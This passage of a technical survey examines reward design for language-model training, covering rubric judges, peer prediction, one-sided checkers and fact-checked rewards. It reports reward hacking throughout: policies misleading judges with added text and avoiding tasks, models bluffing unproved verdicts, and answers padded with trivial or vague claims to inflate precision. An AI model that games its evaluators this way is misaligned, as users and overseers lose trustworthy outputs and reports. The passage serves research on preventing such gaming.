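| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

This is one of the few comparisons of different kinds of content before and after training. Disclaimers, which contain little that a judge could refute, more than doubled. Specific assertions rose by 60%, almost as much in proportion as topic mentions and lists, though by fewer percentage points. The policy therefore added general content without giving up specific content. The table counts criteria, though, so it does not show what share of an answer's claims were general.

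Longer answers also contained more wrong claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same prompt, the number of presence criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline in quality. Adding criteria would help with known problems, but catching unanticipated errors would require checking every claim separately.

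The strong judge reduced the decline in quality. Ratings of overall quality made without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### How often judges accept too much

LLM judges often accept answers they should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 but rejected only 16.2% of right ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the errors made by the three best came from accepting wrong answers.

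For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues measured errors as shares of all verdicts, including correct ones. They compared GPT-5.4 with the other two panel members, and they compared the remaining judges with the full panel.

| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
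| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader except GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted more criteria than it wrongly rejected. But the answers failed most criteria, which left more opportunities to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. If the answers met 30% of the criteria, roughly what the panel's early scores suggest, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 15% of the unmet medical criteria and wrongly rejected about 23% of the met ones. By these rates, it was too strict on medical questions and too lenient on science questions, while Qwen3-30B-A3B was far too lenient on both.

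One clearer exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that Gupta and Joshi cite. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how a developer uses it. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges' verdicts on individual criteria from instruction-following tasks. When GPT-4.1 judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was 82.2%. It fell to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 judged the whole list at once. Mahmoud and colleagues used whole lists, but when they tried having each criterion judged separately on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

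Balanced accuracy on criteria that several judges had disputed ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3. The o3 score is probably too high, because Pan and colleagues had used o3 and one other model to decide the correct verdicts. Adding more judges only partly solves the problem because they tend to make the same errors. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

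### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also grade more carefully by reasoning before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this on general user requests. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. They then trained policies on rewards from the small judges and evaluated those policies with the gold-standard judge.

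Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up scoring high with that judge and low with the gold standard. Larger judges only delayed this. The table shows how well judges with different training agreed with the gold standard (100 is perfect).

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's final gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
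| 8B, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore poorly predicted what happened in training. Rubrics made the 14B judge the most accurate of the four, but the policy still exploited it.

The high scores were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge about the quality of the response. Warning the gold-standard judge about this in its instructions did not help. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Unlike a debate, this setup had no opponent to point out the trick.

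The policy had learned to produce answers that misled a judge it never trained against, probably because the small judge had inherited the gold standard's way of reasoning. A panel of stronger models may share such weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their panel with medical and science experts, and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as much as experts typically agree with each other.

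A judge's weakness matters only if the policy learns to exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave rubric judges known biases. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

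Peer prediction avoids asking a judge whether an answer is right. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable model B's answer is, first from the question alone and then after reading model A's answer. Model A's score is the improvement:

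score = log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose model B attributes low hemoglobin in pregnancy to plasma expansion, and the expert initially gives this answer a probability of 0.20. This probability and the others below are invented.

| Model A's answer | Probability of B's answer after reading it | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma expands more than red cells, diluting the blood | 0.60 | 1.10 |
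| Pregnancy changes the blood in many ways | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| The body destroys red cells during pregnancy | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The expert only needs to know which answers tend to go together, not why hemoglobin falls. The vague answer gets almost no credit because it barely helps predict what model B will write. A rubric judge who filled in the missing explanation would have given the vague answer full credit.

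If all models share the same expectations about one another's answers, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model can gain by changing its strategy alone. Qiu and colleagues prove that this remains approximately true when expectations differ, if there are enough models and experts from the same population.

In the main training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. It recovered most of the lost accuracy after training on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, yet its scores worked better than the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion. The recovery shows that the method can repair deliberate damage, but models that had not been trained to deceive changed little, so there is less evidence that it can make an ordinary model more accurate.

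Small experts often detected deception better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that cannot solve the problem relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and receives a lower score. They found a similar pattern with the reading policy that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF.

Peer prediction scores also correlated better with correctness when the expert was small. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was 0.19, compared with −0.02 for an LLM judge of the same size. With 7 billion parameters, it was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for the judge. A developer with a capable judge may therefore do better to use it instead of peer prediction.

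*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as a reward in GRPO. The method scores each response against others from the same model, along with a prediction of what those others will be. Training on this reward reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as much as training on true answers did.

Peer prediction can also reward a shared falsehood, because one model's misconception helps predict another's. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

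## A checker that can refute a claim but not confirm it

A rubric judge can wrongly accept or reject an answer, but a sound test suite errs only by accepting programs whose bugs it misses. Bottman and Oblomkov based their experiments on this asymmetry. Their models judged Python functions, half of them faulty. A model that answered "correct" earned a fixed reward b, whether or not the function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it earned r when its counterexample exposed a fault and nothing otherwise.

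When a function is faulty, the false answer "correct" is therefore always rewarded, while "buggy" is rewarded only if the counterexample works. Bottman and Oblomkov had hidden tests that would have exposed every faulty function, but they left these out of the reward so that each faulty function would represent one whose bug the available tests miss.

### When the bluff wins

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work before reinforcement learning begins. An attempt then earns pr on average. Suppose the model writes n answers about one faulty function, k of them bluffs and the rest attempts. The expected average reward is

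average = (k × b + (n − k) × pr) / n

GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average. Subtracting it from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives

bluff: b − average = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: pr − average = k/n × (pr − b)

The mix of answers affects the size of these differences but not their sign. Bluffs spread when pr/b is below 1, and attempts spread when it is above 1.

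One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, had p = 0.735. Attempts beat bluffs only if r exceeds b/0.735, or about 1.36b. With b = 0.3, as in the Python experiments, the threshold is 0.408. The table shows the calculation for a group of three bluffs and five attempts at two values of r that Bottman and Oblomkov used.

| r | pr/b | Average reward of an attempt | Group average | Bluff, relative to average | Attempt, relative to average |
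|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.291 | +0.009 | −0.006 |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.347 | −0.047 | +0.028 |

A checker that only accepts or rejects gives the same reward to every answer it fails to refute. In that case r = b, and pr/b equals p, which is below 1 for any model whose counterexamples sometimes fail, so the reward favors the bluff wherever the tests miss the bug. The experiment represents the worst case, in which the tests catch no bluffs. Real tests would catch some. If they exposed 60% of the faulty functions, a bluff would earn 0.4b on average, and by the same arithmetic the coder would need r to exceed only 0.54b.

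In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a similar rule for checkers that make random mistakes. If a checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, GRPO gradually eliminates the wrong ones, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, the wrong ones take over. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial checking errors, and accuracy rose or fell as the rule predicts. In the bluffing experiment, pr corresponds to the acceptance rate for right answers and b to the rate for wrong ones. But Rad and colleagues held the checker's error rates fixed, whereas p can rise during training.

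### Thresholds in seven conditions

No short certificate can prove a Python function correct, so Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles, where a checker can certify either verdict. The puzzles use a simple form of Datalog, a language of facts and rules. For example, a puzzle might state p1 and p2 as facts and add two rules, that p3 follows from p1 and p2 and that p4 follows from p3. The model must say whether p4 is derivable. Here it is, and the model can prove it by listing the steps. If the last rule required p6 instead of p3, p4 would not be derivable, and the model could prove that by listing everything that does follow. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of b for an unproved "derivable", so that it was treated like the verdict "correct" on a Python function.

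They also trained a model on grade-school math problems, with the guaranteed reward given for "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't affect GRPO, which only compares rewards with their average, and it gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold is λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34, which agrees with Chow's rule, an older result on when a classifier should abstain.

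An honest response means calling a faulty function buggy, calling an underivable goal underivable, or answering a math problem. A run survived if the model was honest on at least 60% of such items at the end, and collapsed if it was honest on 20% or less. The table shows the two closest ratios where every run survived at one and every run collapsed at the other. "Pretrained" puzzle models were first trained with rewards only for valid certificates.

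| Condition | p | pr/b at which all runs collapsed | pr/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-level puzzles, pretrained | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles with three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-level puzzles, pretrained | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Python, 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
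| Grade-school math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The prediction had no adjustable constants, and no run above 1 ended in collapse. The exact position of the threshold is less certain, because the Python runs leave a gap from 0.95 to 2.00 and most entries in the last two columns are based on one or two runs.

The math runs show how abrupt the change can be. With a quarter of the threshold penalty, the model abstained on 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in another. With four times the threshold penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight tries before training. With 1.25 times the threshold penalty, which puts pr/b at 0.94, it still answered 94% of the problems, although by the simple comparison it should have stopped answering.

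### Why some runs recover

The math model kept answering because its accuracy rose during training. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile once the model is right 75% of the time, and it reached that accuracy within 40 steps. A run that starts below the threshold can therefore recover if attempts improve before bluffs replace them, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race.

To test the explanation, they paired runs on the logic puzzles with a control in which each attempt received reward r with probability p, whether or not its certificate was valid. The average reward at the start was the same in both, but in the control better attempts received no extra reward. The table covers the nine pairs below the threshold.

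| Puzzles | pr/b | Pairs | Honest at the end, with checker | Honest at the end, with random pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.80 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.93 | 1 | 76% | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.95 | 4 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| Three-level | 0.92 | 3 | 20–47% | 0–0.2% |

Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended somewhere between. All nine runs with random pay collapsed. If the checker made no difference, chance would produce a gap in survival this large about 1.5% of the time. Random pay did not cause collapse by itself, since two other random-pay runs, both above the threshold, survived.

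At a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of valid attempts on fresh puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 with the checker, which lifted the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. To test whether the models had raised this share by attempting only easy puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared results on the same puzzles before and after training. Of a 12-point rise in validity during training, about 11 points came from better attempts and 1 from easier puzzles.

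If the attempts disappear first, recovery becomes very unlikely. When 99% of answers are bluffs, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an attempt, and GRPO has nothing to compare in a group without one. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with an option that they wanted an agent to use only when necessary. The agent could try to solve a maze for a reward of 1, or walk to an easily reached safe square for less. With one common algorithm, the agent soon learned to always go to the safe square if the reward there was 0.3 or more. They prove that the learning signal shrinks as one outcome approaches certainty, so further training does almost nothing to change the agent's behavior.

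Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Two runs at 0.93 were equally honest for the first 30 steps, but one ended at 76% and the other at 35%. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simulation to other runs to estimate the odds of survival. For the three-level puzzles, they recorded in advance its prediction that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every random-pay run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, and all three random-pay runs collapsed. However, the checked runs fell further than the simulation predicted before climbing back.

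### The pull from functions that really are correct

So far the comparison has considered only faulty functions. The other half of the training set is correct, and there "correct" is the right verdict. Reinforcing it on those functions also makes it more likely on faulty ones, because the same model parameters produce both verdicts. Attempts therefore become more common from the first step only if

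p̃ × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

Here κ is the pull from the correct functions. Its ingredients are:

- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is about faulty functions and correct functions. Each function adds h × (1 − h), where h is the probability of the verdict "buggy". That is 0.25 for an even split and 0 if the model always gives the same verdict.
- c is the average reward the model loses by giving the wrong verdict on a correct function. In the Python task it equals b.
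- s measures how far an update on correct functions shifts the verdict on faulty ones, compared with an update on other faulty ones. It is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if everything does.
- p̃ is the success rate p, with more weight on functions about which the model is undecided.

For the 3B coder, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. With p̃ = 0.67, r must exceed b by a factor of 1.92/0.67, or about 2.9, for attempts to become more common immediately. The simple comparison gave a factor of 1.36. Equivalently, the original ratio, pr/b, must exceed about 2.1 instead of 1.

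The pull is temporary because W_o is close to 0 and κ disappears once the model consistently calls correct functions correct. A run with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore move toward bluffing at first and then recover, provided that some attempts remain. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's share of faulty functions called buggy fell from 66% to 26% after ten steps and 0% after thirty, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini's share fell from 65% to 7% and was back at 49% after 200 steps. A developer who checked either model at step 30 would probably have judged the run a failure. The dip was smaller on the two-level puzzles, where models at similar ratios fell from 99% honest to 84–94% and then recovered.

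In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from the coder's training set. The dip disappeared, and the model labeled 92% of faulty functions as buggy after ten steps. But by step 30 it also labeled every correct function as buggy, because training no longer discouraged that.

### Paying too much for the honest verdict

A milder form of this problem appears in ordinary training when r is too high. Reinforcing "buggy" on faulty functions makes it more likely on correct ones too. This outweighs the correct functions' own pull when

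p̃ × r/b > 1 + (W_o × c) / (s′ × W_t × b)

where s′ measures how strongly updates carry over in this direction. For both Python models the ceiling is at about pr/b = 2.15–2.2, barely above the 2.1 that avoids the dip. The table shows how the models ended up, with the plain average of the two shares as a measure of overall accuracy.

| pr/b | Coder: faulty called buggy | Coder: correct called correct | Coder: average | Phi: faulty called buggy | Phi: correct called correct | Phi: average |
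|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73.0% | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68.0% | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% | 66% | 78% | 72.0% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69.0% | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, the two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, so both were less accurate than at a ratio of 2. A developer who tracked only how many bugs the model reported would have preferred the higher reward. The best results were only 2.5 to 3.5 points above the starting models, and with a single run per setting, differences that small could be partly due to chance.

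### Generous first, then less so

A model that has improved its attempts and settled its verdicts on the other items should tolerate a lower r. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with a checker at an r/b ratio well above 1, then lowers r to the intended value once the model's success rate multiplied by the intended r/b exceeds 1.

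On the two-level puzzles, 100 steps at a ratio of 3 raised the success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. Bottman and Oblomkov then lowered r to a value that gave a ratio of 0.95 for the original model and 1.06 for the improved one. The improved model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. Four runs trained at the lower r from the start first fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then ended at 68–85%. When rewards in the first 100 steps were random, the success rate did not rise. After r was lowered, that model fell to 29% honest before ending at 83%, so the checker helped by preventing the temporary drop.

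The benefit was larger on the three-level puzzles, where the generous phase rewarded only valid certificates and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. At r = 1.39b, three runs from the resulting model never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%, compared with 20–47% for three runs without the generous phase. However, all three successful runs started from the same improved model. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on Python, where a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would exceed the ceiling.

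When a checker can certify both verdicts, as it can in the puzzles, a developer can set b to 0. Models trained with this reward stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. An experiment on uncheckable claims needs this comparison, because the same kind of model bluffed on the same puzzles only when it was rewarded for unproved claims.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that labels every goal derivable might have lost the ability to recognize underivable goals, or it might still distinguish them internally. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before reinforcement learning began. The probe used the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, and was 99% accurate on the two-level puzzles.

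They then applied the unchanged probe to ten collapsed models. Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, it still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But the scores of underivable puzzles had shifted so far that the probe labeled 55–98% of them derivable at its original cutoff. A developer using that cutoff would have missed much of the bluffing.

In the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, a probe did little better than guessing on misleading programs. The difference may be because the puzzle models could solve most of their tasks before training, so there was a clear distinction for the probe to find. Even for the puzzle models, the probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not how the model uses it.

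### Larger models and other training set-ups

Bottman and Oblomkov's models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. The threshold may also differ under standard GRPO, which divides each group's relative rewards by their standard deviation, a step Bottman and Oblomkov left out. If all attempts in a group succeed, the rewards differ only by r − b, and dividing by this small spread strengthens the push toward attempts. They calculate that including the step would lower the threshold on the two-level puzzles from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model this way.

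*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, with 35 billion parameters, to judge competitive programming solutions, and let it run code to look for failures. A trial run rewarded only the right verdict, on a training set in which 85% of programs were faulty. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one. It had apparently learned to guess "faulty". In the bluffing experiment, the unsupported verdict was the opposite one, but in both cases the model could earn reward without producing evidence.

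Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward for a faulty program depend on a working counterexample:

| Result on a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| Code that generates a test input and runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal under the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Correct type of failure | 0.05 |

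The model still didn't have to give evidence when it judged a program acceptable, but it received the reward of 1 for that verdict only if the program had passed the official tests. Training raised the share of faulty programs for which the model found a working counterexample from 40.6% to 62.7%, and its verdict accuracy on a new benchmark from 71.4% to 87.4%. Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 when the model accepted a faulty program. With this penalty, 81.0% of the model's acceptances on hard problems were right, up from 77.8%, but it recognized only 62.9% of the good programs, down from 76.7%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

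The model also explained each verdict in words, but training did not reward it for correct explanations. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of them and found 83% correct, 16% incorrect and fewer than 1% too generic to guide a repair. The model's counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct explanations that came with one, but for only 10.3% of the incorrect or generic ones. Few explanations were vague after training, but there was no such review beforehand, so it is unclear whether the reward made them more specific.

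### Learning only from refutations

Developers can also leave accepted answers out of training. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) use the term "one-sided verifiability" for cases where a checker's rejections are reliable but many of the answers it accepts are wrong. They measured this for several checkers on answers from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

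| Task | Checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the checker caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programs) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programs) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | Format and range checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
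| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The same model, looking for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

A checker is not necessarily misleading, even if most of the answers it accepts are wrong. On TACO, the public tests caught 88% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. Most accepted programs were still wrong because the model rarely wrote a correct one. By Rad and colleagues' rule, GRPO should still improve accuracy with such a checker if the checker's mistakes are random. The danger is a systematic mistake, such as accepting the same wrong approach every time.

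Negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly raises that of accepted ones. For each rejected answer, the quantity to minimize is

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where Δ is the log-probability of the answer under the current model minus its log-probability under the original model, and β is a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 0.1. The downward push is 2/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). It equals 1 when the probability has not changed and fades as the answer becomes rarer, so training does not keep suppressing an answer that has almost disappeared.

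NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of accepted answers in the group. If 12 of 16 answers fail, the weight is 4/16 = 0.25, and the total weight on failures is 12 × 0.25 = 3. If only 4 fail, the weight is 0.75 and the total is again 4 × 0.75 = 3. If all 16 fail, the weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, because there is no evidence that suppressing these failures would lead to better answers.

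In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed that penalizing a wrong answer moves its probability to the alternatives in proportion to the probability the model already gave them. Their checker was an answer key, so its acceptances were as reliable as its rejections. On competition mathematics, training only on wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to GRPO's 76.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%, but it fell to 91.2% when they trained only on right answers. They also tested a version that kept the reward for right answers at a tenth of its usual weight, which Xu and colleagues compared with NOPO.

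The table gives the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 1, 16 or 512 attempts. A solution counted as correct if it passed the full test suite.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted method | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was much better at getting the first answer right, but NOPO was better at producing at least one right answer in many attempts. A user who has only the public tests can discard the solutions that fail but still has to choose among the rest. Before training, 20.7% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. That share fell to 16.6% after NOPO and rose after GRPO.

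With 16 attempts, NOPO beat GRPO in nine of ten combinations of task and model size. Its advantage was 3 to 7 percentage points on programs and logic grids, but almost nothing on OlympiadBench, where the checker caught so few errors that NOPO had little to learn from. The main results come from problems the models had trained on, though without the hidden tests or true answers. On three collections of programming problems outside the training set, models averaged 29.5% after NOPO, 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% without training. Long training on refutations alone can make a model's output increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues evaluated the last version saved before that happened.

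NOPO therefore suits tasks where the checker catches a good share of errors and the user can allow many attempts. It also needs every answer to be checkable. Xu and colleagues' models met this condition because they had to submit a program or a definite solution. In Bottman and Oblomkov's Python task, a model could instead bluff by answering "correct", and the tests would never refute that answer if they missed the bug. Negative-only training would penalize the 26.5% of the coder's counterexamples that fail but not these bluffs, pushing the model toward "correct".

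## Rewards that count or weight only checkable claims

A biography written by a language model may contain thirty separate claims, including some that a web search can settle and some that nothing could. A developer who wants to reward accuracy has to decide how claims that the search cannot settle affect the score. That decision determines whether the score rewards vague or trivial sentences.

### From an answer to a score

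Most fact-checked rewards use a pipeline that researchers first built for evaluation. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe a version that works sentence by sentence:

1. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. If not, it returns "No Verifiable Claim" and the sentence drops out.
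2. The model rewrites what remains so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It splits the sentence into single facts, called atomic claims, while preserving relations such as cause or negation.
4. A search system retrieves evidence for each claim, and a verifier labels the claim "supported" or "not supported".

The simplest reward is precision, the share of atomic claims that the evidence supports. Dropping opinions before scoring makes sense for evaluation, because an opinion is not a factual error. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same filter in its extraction prompt, which excludes any "subjective judgment, evaluation, or opinion".

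In training, the filter creates an incentive. Suppose a policy writes about an invented botanist, Marta Lind, and knows when and where she was born but little about her career. It could write any of these:

- **Specific:** "Marta Lind was born in Bergen in 1871. She studied in Uppsala and described 40 species of moss."
- **Vague:** "Marta Lind was born in Bergen in 1871. She had a restless mind and left a lasting mark on botany."
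- **Short:** "Marta Lind was born in Bergen in 1871."

The specific version contains four atomic claims. If the evidence supports only the birthplace and the year, the precision is 2/4 = 0.5. In the vague version, the second sentence isn't counted, so the precision is 2/2 = 1. The short version also scores 1, so adding the vague sentence doesn't lower the score.

### Ignoring, penalizing or gating

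A developer can penalize uncheckable claims, rather than ignore them, by counting each one as unsupported. A stricter option is a gate, which rejects the whole answer if too much of it is uncheckable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a gate in which an LLM judge scores the answer's claims for verifiability, relevance and faithfulness to the policy's reasoning. If any score falls below a threshold, the answer earns −1. Otherwise, each supported claim earns 0.4 and each unsupported one earns −0.6.

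| Version | Ignore | Penalize | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Vague | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Short | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

The last column assumes that the vague sentence pushes the answer below the verifiability threshold. All three rules score the short version higher than the specific one, which is reasonable if the career details are wrong. Only the rule that ignores uncheckable claims gives the vague and short versions the same score.

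Many pipelines ignore opinions but penalize objective claims when the search finds no evidence for them, labeling them "not supported", the same as falsehoods. Suppose Lind did exchange letters with a village teacher, but only an archive records this. Adding that fact to the short biography lowers its precision to 2/3, while adding "left a lasting mark on botany" leaves it at 1. This rewards the policy for replacing claims that are hard to check with claims that nobody can check.

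The gate prevents this, but with a fixed penalty of −1, the policy can sometimes score higher by failing the gate than by passing it. A ten-claim answer with four supported claims earns 4 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.6 = −2, which is worse than the penalty. A short answer containing only safe claims scores higher than either, so the problem arises only when the policy knows almost nothing about the subject.

Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B in stages, one of which rewarded only passing the gate's checks. That stage raised the judge's ratings for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness, but the judge was the same small model that had supplied the reward. The share of supported claims in biographies fell from 51.5% to 49.2%. It then rose to 64.7% when Liu and Wang trained the policy to match its stated confidence in each claim to the evidence, and to 65.9% with the full reward. The gate may have kept the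 claims checkable, but most of the gain in accuracy came with the confidence training.

### True but beside the point

A policy can also raise its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to pass. It can state vague or trivial truths, or repeat the facts most likely to be right. *Core* (2024) described both methods and proposed counting only claims that are informative and unique.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) turned claim-by-claim checking into a reward for reinforcement learning. With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

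reward = S / (1 + T) + λ₁ × log(1 + S) + λ₂ × relevance

where an LLM judge rates relevance and the λs are weights. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) notes, the terms for detail and relevance are there to prevent overly short answers. But even S / (1 + T) alone grows with every safe claim. The short biography earns 2/3 = 0.67. With ten additional truths, such as that Bergen is in Norway and that mosses are plants, it earns 12/13 = 0.92. The same padding raises the specific biography, with its two unsupported claims, from 2/5 = 0.40 to 12/15 = 0.80. A vague sentence adds nothing to S, so this reward draws the policy toward the trivially true and not toward the uncheckable.

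Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested this reward, which they call FactGRPO, and four other methods for making models more factual. They trained each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and evaluated them all the same way. They found at least one filler claim, their term for a supported claim that does not address the prompt, in 36% of the FactGRPO policy's biographies. On average, biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards. The relevance term did little to prevent this, contributing only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

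The table shows the results for biographies and how many supported claims an LLM judge considered irrelevant. The last two columns are calculated from the average counts that Amatya and colleagues report. The general questions come from Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that ask for facts.

| Policy | Claims per biography | Precision | Irrelevant share of supported claims, biographies | Same, general questions |
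|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 12% | 20% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 8% | 20% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 11% | 20% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 12% | 19% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 11% | 25% |
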